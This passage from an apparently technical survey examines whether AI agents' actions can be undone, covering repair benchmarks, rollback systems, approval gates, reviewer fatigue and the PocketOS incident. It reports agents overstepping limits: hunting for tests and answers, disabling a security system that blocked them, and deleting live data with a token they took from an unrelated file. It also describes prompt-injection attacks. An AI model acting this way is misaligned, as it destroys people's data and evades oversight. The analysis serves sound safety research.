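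The agents often repaired failures they had not diagnosed correctly. In runs without noise, STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 fixed 89% of the failures it had diagnosed correctly and 62% of those it had not. It needed an average of 1.9 attempts after a correct diagnosis and 3.8 after a wrong one. Undo makes such guessing much safer, but each wrong guess may still affect customers.

STRATUS did worst on 13 new problems of kinds missing from the older benchmarks. It repaired 83% of the problems that Clark and colleagues took from AIOpsLab and ITBench, but only 59% of the new ones, which fell to 31% when noise was added. In one new problem, a disk intermittently failed to return data. STRATUS and Claude Code attributed the failure to the application in every run and never proposed checking the disk.

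Real services also have several faults at once. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) injected about sixty faults in an hour, with around six active at any time. Each fault lasted between four and twelve minutes, and the agent had a turn every two minutes. The score gave equal weight to grouping the alerts from each fault, finding its source and repairing it in time. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, and the agents almost never finished a repair while the fault was still active. The schedule is deliberately harsher than a normal hour, but the result is still a bad sign for a method that makes one change at a time and relies on comparing the whole system before and after.

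Tian and colleagues also measure the harm that the STRATUS proof leaves out. At each moment, they add the share of requests that fail to the share that take longer than 2.5 seconds, cap the sum at 100%, and multiply it by the number of requests arriving. They total this over the whole run and divide by the total from a run with the same faults and no agent. If 1,000 requests arrive each minute, and 10% fail and 5% are slow for four minutes, that makes 600 bad requests. If the run without an agent had 500, the result is 120%, which means the agent made the service worse. The count includes the minutes during a repair, so it captures any harm done in the middle stage of a plan that goes from 12 to 18 to 9.

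### Repairs that leave damage behind

A service can be working again and still have problems that no alert reports. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checked for such problems after 18 combinations of agent and model had each attempted 12 maintenance tasks three times. The agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked, 80.9% of those on whether the repair would last, for instance through a restart, and 38.9% of those on whether they had cleaned up afterwards. The cleanup figure comes from only two tasks, so it may not be typical. The best combination, Claude Code with the model Fable 5, completed 77.8% of its attempts perfectly.

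A severity score taken right after the repair would miss most of these failures. If an agent changes a network setting on the running machine but not in the saved configuration, the alerts clear but the fault returns at the next restart. In another task, based on a real incident at a university computing centre, some agents repaired the trust between two systems but cut off a third machine in the process.

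Gao and colleagues also used a language model to look for dangerous actions in the agents' logs. The review flagged 27 of 16,511 commands, and 22 of those were attempts to find the tests or the answers. Three others destroyed files, either by deleting live data belonging to one copy of a distributed database or by wiping a machine to make it rejoin its group. The remaining two switched off a security system across seven machines because one of its rules was blocking the agents. The rate is low, but the logs and the review were incomplete, so the true number may be higher.

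One common mistake also undermines the STRATUS proof's assumption that reading data leaves the system unchanged. In a database recovery task, the agents had to rescue changes from a write-ahead log, a file in which a database records changes before applying them. Opening the database could make it process the log and discard the evidence. Agents in 13 of the 18 combinations made this mistake at least once. The harm happens before the agent has begun a repair that it could undo.

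### When the agent does not know whether it acted

An agent can also do damage by repeating an action that already worked. Suppose it sends a payment service a request to renew a $1,200 subscription. The service charges the customer, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent gets an error and tries again, and the customer pays twice.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) staged failures like this on simulated business software. Every task was run twice, once normally and once with a fault, to separate agents that cannot do the task from agents that cannot recover. In the main study, two small Llama models completed 83.5% of the normal runs. When the confirmation went missing, they recovered in only 46.7% of the cases where they had completed the normal run. A simple rule of retrying after any error produced a duplicate action in 53.3% of the trials.

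More recent models did no better. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 80.7% of its normal runs, but with the simple retry rule it recovered from only 21.1% of the faults and caused duplicates in 65.6% of trials. GLM-5.2 had a similar recovery rate and caused duplicates in 51.3% of trials. These rates are imprecise because there were only 12 tasks. The retry rule is part of the software around the model, so the failures are not due to the model alone.

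The best response depends on when the fault occurs. The table combines the two recent models' results on four tasks and includes only cases in which they could do the task normally.

| Recovery method | Fault before the change | Fault partway through | Fault after the change, before the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | 77.2% | 0% | 43.1% |
| Retry with an identifying key | 77.4% | 0% | 46.0% |
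| Check what happened, then retry | 76.9% | 25.9% | 75.0% |

An identifying key is a label that the agent attaches to a request so that the server can recognise a repeat and ignore it. It works only if the server supports it, and only three servers did across the full set of 12 tasks. When Sah and colleagues added support to all 12, recovery rose from 33.2% to 97.2% and the duplicates disappeared. This is encouraging because the fix is ordinary engineering and doesn't require a better model. However, a company can make it only on servers it controls.

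Faults partway through a change are the hardest, because the system is in neither the old state nor the new one. Checking first worked in only one of the four tasks, where the agent could see that the new version of a cloud service was already running and only had to switch the traffic over. In a task with the version-control program Git, the interrupted command had left a lock file behind, and every later command failed because nothing removed it. STRATUS could help with such half-finished changes by restoring the earlier state where it has saved one. Sah and colleagues left that method out of their comparison because an agent cannot take a snapshot of somebody else's payment service.

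### Making up for what cannot be restored

If the agent cannot restore the earlier state, it may be able to take a compensating action, such as a refund. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, bring this idea to teams of language-model agents. They build on the saga, a method that Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced in 1987 for long-running database work. A saga divides a job into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ and pairs each step with a compensating action C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ. If step Tⱼ fails, the software runs

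Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₂, C₁

in that order, because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

Suppose an agent books a hotel, then a train, then a flight, and the flight booking fails. The agent cancels the train and then the hotel. SagaLLM also records which steps depend on which, to work out what a failure affects. If the hotel keeps a $40 cancellation fee, the traveller has no bookings, as before, but is $40 poorer. Chang and Geng describe the result as a return to the original state, which is too strong here.

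The order of the steps therefore affects the expected loss, and the step that is hardest to reverse should usually come last. In an example with invented figures, cancelling a hotel costs $40, cancelling a flight costs $200, and each booking fails 10% of the time. An agent that books the hotel first pays for a cancellation only if the flight booking then fails, so its average loss is 0.1 × $40, or $4. If it books the flight first, the average loss is $20.

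Sagas also let other people see the unfinished job. If the agent has booked a hotel room and is still trying to book a flight, the hotel may turn away another guest, and cancelling the room later doesn't help that guest. A stricter method, two-phase commit, makes every service agree before any goes ahead. Chang and Geng rejected it because it needs more coordination and can leave agents stuck waiting for an answer.

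A compensating action can itself fail, for example if the train company's website is down. Sah and colleagues list this as a separate type of fault but did not test it. They also did not test sagas, because the agents in their study had no ready-made list of compensating actions. Chang and Geng's scenarios include planning a Thanksgiving dinner and the journeys to a wedding, so they provide little evidence of how often compensation works on live systems.

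Sometimes the agent can avoid the problem by waiting. *Cordon* (2026) separates changes within the agent's own workspace, which software can roll back, from effects that outsiders can see, such as messages. The software has to delay, audit or compensate for these outside effects. A repair agent could write its email to customers during the repair but send it only after the repair passes its checks. Waiting doesn't work when the outside effect is part of the repair, such as asking another company to reset a connection.

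### Restoring the agent and restoring the world

A language-model agent keeps a record of what it has read, tried and concluded. Resetting this record does not undo the agent's changes to files or services. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) present a system that saves the agent's record and working files together and can restore both to the same moment. After a restore, the agent keeps a short note about what went wrong. The researchers tested several versions of the system with GPT-5.4 on 82 long engineering tasks.

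| What the agent could do after a mistake | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Restore its record and its files, and keep a note | 87.8% |
| Restore its files and keep a note | 65.9% |
| Carry on without restoring anything | 62.2% |
| Restore its record and its files, without a note | 51.2% |
| Restore its record and keep a note | 43.9% |

The last row is the most important for live systems. An agent that restored its record but not its files did considerably worse than one that restored nothing, probably because it carried on as if its earlier changes had never happened. The agent also did worse without a note, which makes sense because an agent that has no reminder of its mistake is likely to repeat it.

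One task shows the difference between restoring files and replacing them. The agent had to repair a program for reading astronomical images and leave six deliberately damaged test files untouched. An agent without rewind used a wrong setting and overwrote the six files with valid images. It later made new damaged files, which the program correctly rejected, but their contents differed from the originals and the agent failed the final check. With AgentRewind, the agent made the same mistake, then went back to the point just before it and recovered the original files. It kept its earlier repairs to the program, noted the dangerous setting and passed all ten checks.

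AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's working folder. Zhuang and colleagues state that it cannot undo network requests or calls to outside services. If an agent had emailed the six files to a colleague before being rewound, its record would no longer show the email, but the colleague would still have it. Unless the note mentioned the email, the agent might send it again.

Few systems go even this far. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) reviewed 435 works related to agents that keep information from one task to the next, and found that 27 (about 6%) offered any kind of rollback. That count includes three different abilities: correcting the agent's stored information, compensating for a half-finished job, and undoing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. They found the last ability even rarer. Their collection is not exhaustive, and it leaves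 out much ordinary database software that has supported rollback for decades. But an operator who connects a language-model agent to a payment system or a customer database should assume the agent cannot undo its actions there unless someone has built and tested a way to do so.

An agent has to judge actions like these before it takes them. STRATUS blocks a few commands in advance but otherwise lets the agent act and judges the result. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026) treats repair as a choice between carrying out an action, handing the case to a person, gathering more evidence and doing nothing. The policy has to keep operational risk within a limit while it repairs as many faults as it can. In tests with staged faults on a model train-booking service, this method gave the best balance of success and safety among those compared.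 It can refuse an action that no undo agent could reverse, but only if it recognises in time that the action is irreversible.

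## Checking whether an action can be undone before taking it

An agent can restore a file if it saved a copy, but it can't recall an email it has sent. Some designers therefore use software that checks actions before the agent takes them and requires a person's approval only for those that can't be undone.

Language-model agents act through tool calls, which can be sorted by whether their effects can be undone before they run. A tool call is a structured request to another program that names a tool, such as one that sends email, and supplies arguments, such as the address and the text. An approval gate between the agent and its tools can inspect each call and either pass it on or hold it.

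### Five classes of action

In November 2026, Waghmare and Sufi published a scheme with five classes, each with a suggested policy.

| Class | Name | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing | Act |
| R1 | Restorable | The agent puts back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify someone |
| R2 | Compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable state at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
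| R3 | Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time |
| R4 | Irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act without explicit authorisation |

A call with several effects takes the class of the effect that is hardest to reverse. The classes apply only when the tool does what the agent requested, so they don't cover malfunctions.

A change belongs in R1 only if it meets three conditions:

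- A full record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history or in a copy made before the call.
- The agent already has the authority to write that state back without anyone's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

Suppose an agent deletes a user account, and a log records exactly which permissions the user had. The log meets the first condition. But if only an administrator can grant those permissions again, the second condition is not met, so the deletion is R3.

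The software puts any call it doesn't recognise in R4. This is a sensible default for a live system, but a newly added tool triggers approval requests until somebody classifies it.

Four ordinary calls show how the classes work.

| Call | Class | Reason | What could change the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | R0 | Reading changes nothing | The tool also runs code that writes somewhere |
| Edit a private file after saving a copy | R1 | The agent can write the copy back | The copy fails, or an outsider sees the new version |
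| Charge a card when a refund is available | R2 | A refund makes up for the charge at a known cost | The refund period ends |
| Email a customer | R4 | The customer may read it at once | Nothing, since deleting the stored message doesn't recall it |

The edit is in R1 only because of the saved copy. The software requires confirmation that the copy exists before allowing the edit, and otherwise puts the edit in the stricter class. It doesn't make the copy itself, so the operator has to provide a backup system. For the card charge, an operator could approve $200 a day in refund fees, and the agent would ask for approval only after it had spent that amount.

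### Why the name of a tool is not enough

A tool can be harmless or destructive depending on its arguments. A file-editing tool, for example, may have a preview option that changes nothing, so Waghmare and Sufi write rules based on the arguments as well as the tool. These rules have to be narrow, because a database query that begins with SELECT, the command for reading data, can still call a function that changes data.

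Whether closing a tab can be undone also depends on the browser and the page, so no single class fits every case. Waghmare and Sufi typed a draft into a web form, closed the browser tab and reopened it. The draft came back from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. In an editor with text formatting, all three browsers lost it. When the page saved the draft locally after every keystroke, all three recovered it.

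Many tools carry labels that describe their effects. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, defines four optional hints: whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches outside systems. Software that follows the standard treats a tool without hints as able to make destructive changes, unsafe to call repeatedly, and connected to outside systems. Hints alone don't prove how a tool behaves, because a dishonest server can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only.

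Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their own classes. Read-only tools became R0, and tools that reach outside became R4. The remaining tools became R3 if destructive and R1 if not. No combination of hints gives R2, so a refundable charge ends up in R4 with the email. For 118 of the 481 tools they could compare, the translation differed from the class they had assigned. In 61 of those cases, the difference would change whether the agent has to ask.

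### When the user changes the request

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses a similar scheme for a different problem, in which a user changes the request while the agent is working on it. It sorts actions into four classes: idempotent, reversible, compensable and irreversible. It uses "idempotent" for actions that change nothing, which is confusing because the word usually means that repeating an action has no further effect. For example, setting a price to $10 is idempotent in the usual sense, but it still changes the shop.

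Zhai and colleagues classify a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction, whereas Waghmare and Sufi classify it as irreversible. A correction repairs most of the damage if the email gave the wrong time for a dinner, but almost none if it contained another customer's medical records. An approval gate often can't distinguish these cases, so classifying email as irreversible is the better default for limiting harm.

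Zhai and colleagues also state a principle about what it takes to undo an action that conflicts with a new request. Undoing an idempotent action takes no effort or money, undoing a reversible one usually takes little, and undoing a compensable one always takes some. If the action was irreversible, the agent can't fully satisfy the new request. This follows from the definitions, and it means that a better model can't make an action easier to undo after the fact, though a company can by changing the tools, for instance by adding a way to cancel an order.

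They then define a task's reversibility ratio, ρ, as the share of its available tools that are idempotent or reversible, and conclude that a run of n steps contains at least (1 − ρ)n irreversible actions on average. That doesn't follow, because ρ depends on which tools an agent has, not how often it uses them. Suppose an agent has four tools and only the one that sends email is neither idempotent nor reversible, so ρ is 0.75. The formula gives an average of at least five irreversible actions in 20 steps, but the agent might spend all 20 reading files.

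Their rule for handling a changed request is more convincing. The agent finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, returns to the point just before it, and compensates for the actions taken from there on. They tested this with the model DeepSeek-V3 on simulated tasks such as planning an event. A separate instance of the same model scored the results from 1 to 5.

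| What the agent does when the request changes | Quality | Completed steps thrown away |
|---|---|---|
| Goes back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Undoes everything and starts again | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Continues under the new request without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 |
| Ignores the new request | 1.99 | 0 |

The rule of going back to the earliest conflict gave about the same quality as starting again and wasted far less work. The tasks suited this rule because the first compensable action always came at step nine, after eight steps worth keeping. The quality result also depends on the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the rule scored 2.07, no better than ignoring the user (2.08), while starting again scored 2.48.

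### POLAR: searching for a way back

In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) use software to look for a sequence of calls that would undo the proposed one, instead of assigning each tool a fixed class. If the software finds no sequence that is good enough, it blocks the call.

A person first uses five relations to write down how each tool's effects can be reversed. Each entry has a weight w, between 0 and 1, for that person's confidence in it.

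| Relation | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses it | Locking and unlocking an account | w |
| The agent can reverse it while some condition holds | Changing the baggage on a reservation | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another action makes up for it at a loss | Changing a flight and paying the fare difference | w × (1 − loss) |
| It uses up something irreplaceable | Redeeming a single-use certificate | 0 |
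| Its effect goes outside the system | Emailing a certificate to a customer | 0 |

POLAR starts from the most recent call and works backwards, checking the conditions against the current database. The whole sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks anything below 0.80.

Suppose an agent plans to change a passenger's baggage and flight, using weights invented for this example. The baggage step scores 0.99. The flight step has a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1, so it scores 0.95 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.855. The sequence gets the lower of the two step scores, 0.855, so POLAR allows it. If the flight step had a loss of 0.2, it would score 0.76 and POLAR would block the sequence. If the agent also planned to email a certificate, the sequence would score 0.

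POLAR scores a sequence by its weakest step, so losses don't add up. Ten flight changes that each score 0.855 still score 0.855 together, although the passenger pays ten times. POLAR calculates a total loss only to choose between sequences that have already passed. It also never tries out the undo sequence, so a mistake in the handwritten relations can let an irreversible call through.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Each of six models attempted 50 tasks three times in each of three businesses. The table shows the average task reward (maximum 1) for two of the businesses.

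| Model | Airline, no gate | Airline, POLAR | Retail, no gate | Retail, POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.291 | 0.473 | 0.047 | 0.076 |
| Nemotron 9B | 0.277 | 0.387 | 0.168 | 0.135 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.351 | 0.462 | 0.213 | 0.113 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.370 | 0.478 | 0.101 | 0.076 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.527 | 0.453 | 0.455 | 0.213 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.660 | 0.541 | 0.383 | 0.173 |

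Across the airline, retail and telecom businesses, POLAR raised the reward in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. The four weaker models improved on the airline tasks, while the two stronger ones got worse. On the retail tasks, the stronger models lost more than half their reward, probably because POLAR blocked returns and exchanges that customers had asked for. With GPT-OSS 120B, it blocked 150 attempts to return delivered goods.

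The airline gains may have little to do with finding ways to undo actions. In a further test with Qwen3 8B, Kang and colleagues let POLAR use only the first relation, exact reversal. No airline tool has an exact reversal, because rebooking a cancelled flight creates a new reservation number. This version therefore blocked nearly every change. It gained 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same set of tests. Presumably a weak agent makes so many wrong changes that refusing most of them helps. The full version does at least give operators a reason they can check for each refusal.

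The rewards don't measure safety either. POLAR blocked 1,745 calls across all the runs, 910 because it found no way to undo them completely and 833 because their effects would reach outside the system. Nobody labelled those calls as harmful or harmless, so the number of accidents prevented is unknown.

Writing relations for every tool also takes work. *There Is No Turning Back* (2021) proposes learning reversibility from the order of events. A learner that always sees a vase intact before seeing it broken can infer that breaking it is irreversible. It would not infer this about opening a door, because it sees doors open and close in either order. Like the reachability penalties described earlier, this method avoids a handwritten list, but on a live system someone would first have to collect examples of the damage.

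### How reliable the labels are

Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help draft classifications for 536 tools on 20 servers. They put 333 tools in R0, the class for tools that don't change anything, and 115 of the remaining 203 in R4.

To check the draft, Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148. Of those ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were stricter and six were more lenient. These figures aren't an error rate, because Sufi co-wrote the scheme and approved most of the ratings in batches that an AI had proposed. They do show that people can apply the same definitions quite differently. Much of the disagreement was about whether an outsider might see a change and who has the authority to reverse it.

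The disagreement was greatest for R1, the class in which an agent may change things without asking. The draft put 31 tools in R1. Sufi kept one there and moved 15 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. If the stricter ratings are right, a gate that used the draft would have let agents use those 30 tools without the required approval, unless the operator's other rules stopped them.

The software also passed all 738 checks of its rules. Waghmare and Sufi derived the expected answers from those same rules, so the result shows that the program follows the rules but doesn't show whether the rules are correct.

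### Replaying old runs through the gate

To see how often a gate would interrupt an agent, Waghmare and Sufi worked out where different policies would have asked for approval in 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Nobody attacked the agent in 1,209 of the runs. The other 949 contained a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker hides in material the agent reads. The attacker succeeded in 47 of these, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of the 47.

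Once the agent has read any data in a session, the gate also assigns R4 to every call that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list.

| Policy | Attack actions held for approval, out of 29 | Approval requests in the 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask about anything that writes | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session-aware gate | 29 | 1,904 |
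| The same gate, with web pages treated as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |

The gate caught 11 more attack actions than the simple read/write rule, with only nine more approval requests. Fetching a web page looks like reading, but the request can carry data out, for example if the agent adds a customer's password to the page's address. The gate treats such a request as a possible disclosure. When Waghmare and Sufi switched off that treatment (last row), the gate caught the same number as the simple rule. All 11 extra catches came from one group of tests, in which the agent uses the workplace chat program Slack.

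This is good evidence for watching what leaves through "read-only" tools, but weak evidence for the five classes. Without the special treatment of web pages, the classes added nothing to the simple rule's coverage.

It was also only a replay, so nobody received an approval request and the agent never had to respond to a refusal, which might have changed the rest of the run. The replay therefore can't show that the gate prevented any harm.

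### Restoring a file over a colleague's work

Restoring a saved copy is a safe way to undo an edit only until someone else changes the same page. Suppose a company's web page lists a delivery time of three days and a returns period of 30 days. An agent saves a copy and then wrongly changes the delivery time to five days. An hour later, a colleague correctly changes the returns period to 60 days. If the agent now restores its copy, it corrects the delivery time but also resets the returns period to 30 days.

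Waghmare and Sufi tested this situation on four small text files with three ways of undoing the edit. A three-way merge compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, then removes only what the agent changed.

| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole copy | Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else edits the file | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
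| A colleague edits another paragraph | Colleague's work erased | File left alone | Agent's edit removed, colleague's work kept |
| A colleague edits the same line | Colleague's work erased | File left alone | File left alone |

The results were the same for all four files. In the example, the merge would give a delivery time of three days and a returns period of 60. If the colleague had changed the delivery time to four days instead, the software could not determine which value was right and would leave the line for a person.

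A test that only compares the restored file with the original would count the worst outcome, losing someone else's later work, as a perfect recovery. The same problem occurs in databases. In another experiment, an agent created a table, someone added a row, and deleting the table returned the database to its original state but lost the new row. In the version-control program Git, a command to undo the latest commit removed a colleague's newer commit and left the agent's mistake in place.

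An undo is safer when it checks that the value the agent wrote is still there. To reverse a price change from $10 to $12, the agent can tell the database to set the price to $10 only where it is still $12. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, this did not overwrite later changes to the same row. They made all the edits one after another, so they didn't test what happens when a colleague saves a change between the check and the restore. Several agents working at once would make such conflicts more likely, and *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that one agent's compensating actions may then have to be coordinated with the others' work.

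An action can therefore move into a less reversible class over time. An edit that the agent could completely undo at nine o'clock may need a person's judgement to undo by ten.

### Reversible does not mean harmless

A reversible action can do serious damage before someone reverses it. Suppose an agent changes a payment setting, which stops sales worth $5,000 a minute, and restores the old setting after ten minutes. The shop has still lost $50,000 in sales. An unnecessary thank-you email, on the other hand, can't be undone but does almost no harm. A check based only on reversibility would allow the setting change and block the email.

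*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions by both reversibility and impact. Fixed rules first block the most dangerous actions, other rules approve the low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest. Waghmare and Sufi partly account for impact by putting changes to availability and access rights in R3, however easy they are to reverse. This would cover an agent shutting down a server, but perhaps not one changing a payment setting.

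Disclosing information to an outsider is the clearest example of an action that cannot be undone, because the outsider keeps what they received. The owner can sometimes limit the consequences, for instance by replacing a leaked password, but has no such remedy for a medical history. Waghmare and Sufi therefore forbid operators from lowering the class of a disclosure.

Their scheme has a gap, though. They classify an edit to a shared document by whether the agent can restore the document, even if the edit notifies the document's followers. A notification that quotes the new text could reach an outsider just as an email would. They acknowledge that this boundary needs clearer rules.

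Two tool calls can also disclose information together when neither would alone. Searching a mailbox changes nothing, and fetching a web page may seem just as harmless, but an agent that does both can leak private messages to a stranger. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol point out that labels on single tools can't capture this risk. They cite programmer Simon Willison's warning about agents that combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally.

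*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes ACRFence, a system that logs irreversible effects so that an agent restored to an earlier point doesn't repeat them. But somebody still has to identify which effects are irreversible.

### What frequent approval requests cost

In the harmless runs of the replay, the session-aware gate would have requested approval for 1,904 of 8,761 calls, or about one in five. Only 119 of the 770 harmless runs that originally succeeded would have finished without a request. The requests would slow the work, and people who see that many tend to stop reading them.

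Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the company also tested whether people would refuse a dangerous one. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

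If people had reviewed the 29 attack actions in the replay with the same care, they would have refused about four with the gate and two or three with the simple read/write rule. The gate's advantage of 11 actions therefore shrinks to about one or two when a tired reviewer makes the final decision. These estimates are rough because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real developer.

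Asking users for approval less often would help, but even testers who had seen few requests approved about five in six of the dangerous commands. Part of the problem may be that individual requests don't show what the agent is trying to do. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3% of individual requests, which suggests that they exercise judgement when they can see the agent's goal.

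*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, in some cases to avoid hundreds of approval requests per session. In 31, the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

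An agent's requests for approval could be more useful if they showed how reversible the action is, for example by displaying "deletes 400 files, no copy exists" next to the command. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and they also recommend making reversibility clearer. They add that software shouldn't treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because the user may just be tired.

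People can also write rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Salerno et al., 2026) compared this with approving each action and with automated review, as 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. It reported that participants' own rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. Most of the overreaching actions went ahead because a person explicitly approved them at the time.

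Experienced users often stop approving individual actions and watch the agent instead. In its earlier study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Interrupting works well when a long task is going wrong, but a deletion that takes a second is finished before the user can stop it.

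Anthropic has another model review each call and block those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. This classifier stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its product is safe. The experiment is stronger evidence, because the testers and the classifier judged the same commands.

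The classifier still let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Anthropic recommends that users continue to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

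## Coding agents that deleted live data

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental firms. The agent was working on a routine task in a test copy of the system, and nobody had asked it to delete anything. The company's founder and its hosting provider both published accounts, so readers can trace the agent's choices and see where a safeguard would have stopped it.

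### Nine seconds at PocketOS

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* is an account by Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS. The coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the staging environment, where developers try out changes before customers see them, when it ran into a credential mismatch. To get past this, it decided to delete a volume, a unit of storage that PocketOS rented from the hosting company Railway. It looked for an API token, a key that lets one program give commands to another, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, which held the live database. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

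Deleting the volume also deleted its backups, because Railway stored them in the same volume. By February 2026, Railway's documentation included a one-line warning about this in a list of caveats. The newest other backup that PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

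Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's post of 27 April announcing that the data had been recovered, and Railway confirmed the recovery by email for Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable, but Railway also keeps offsite "disaster backups" for every customer, according to *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab. He doesn't specify which copy Railway used to restore the data.

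Some later articles get basic facts wrong. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent found a key for AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Crane and Abdelwahab identify it as a Railway token. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, writes that Anthropic operates Cursor. Crane, a Cursor customer, treats them as separate companies, with Cursor making the tool and Anthropic supplying the model.

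Railway confirms the token, the request, the immediate deletion and the recovery. The staging task, the credential mismatch, the token's original purpose and the nine-second figure are known only from Crane's account. Why the agent deleted the volume is least certain. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Live Science cautions that a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation, so the "confession" is a plausible story written afterwards and can't be used as a record of the decision. It is also unclear whether staging and the live system shared the volume or the agent picked the wrong one.

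### What would have stopped it

| What happened | The agent's error | Safeguard | Does it depend on the agent's judgement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent met a credential mismatch and decided to delete a volume | Selection: it chose a drastic action that the task didn't call for | An instruction to ask first | Yes |
| It took a token from an unrelated file | Selection: it used authority that Crane had granted for another purpose | A token that works only in staging | No |
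| It assumed the deletion would affect only staging | Planning: it was wrong about the state of the system | Staging and live systems in separate accounts, with separate tokens | No |
| It sent the request | Planning: it didn't check whether anyone could reverse the deletion | A delay before deletion | No, but a person has to notice in time |
| The backups disappeared too | Planning: it didn't foresee this effect | A backup outside the volume and beyond the token's reach | No |

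PocketOS already had the only safeguard in the table that depends on the agent's judgement. Crane had put explicit safety rules in the project's settings, and the agent also had Cursor's own instructions. Crane calls such instructions "advisory, not enforcing". One rule that the agent quoted forbids destructive Git commands unless the user asks for them. Deleting a volume isn't a Git command, so an agent could follow that rule and still send the request.

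The choice also failed the break-even rule for acting. As an invented example, suppose deleting the volume would save $100 of work and losing the live database would cost $200,000. Deletion is then worthwhile only if the chance of hitting the live database is below 1 in 2,000. The agent had done nothing to establish that the chance was that low, and looking up what the volume contained would have taken almost no effort.

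Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could delete storage. Crane's claim that Railway's tokens can't be limited is only partly right. Railway's *Public API* lists tokens that cover a whole account, one workspace, or one environment within a project. According to Abdelwahab, this token had account-wide access, though he concedes that Railway's design made that kind the easiest to create. But none of the three types appears to restrict which operations a token allows. A token created to manage the live system's web addresses could therefore delete that system's storage, even if it were limited to that environment. It is safer to keep only a staging token on the machine where the agent works.

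Railway also offers tools made for agents, including an assistant that holds destructive changes for a person to review. The PocketOS agent's commands didn't go through that review because its token let it send them directly to an older part of the API, which lacked this safeguard.

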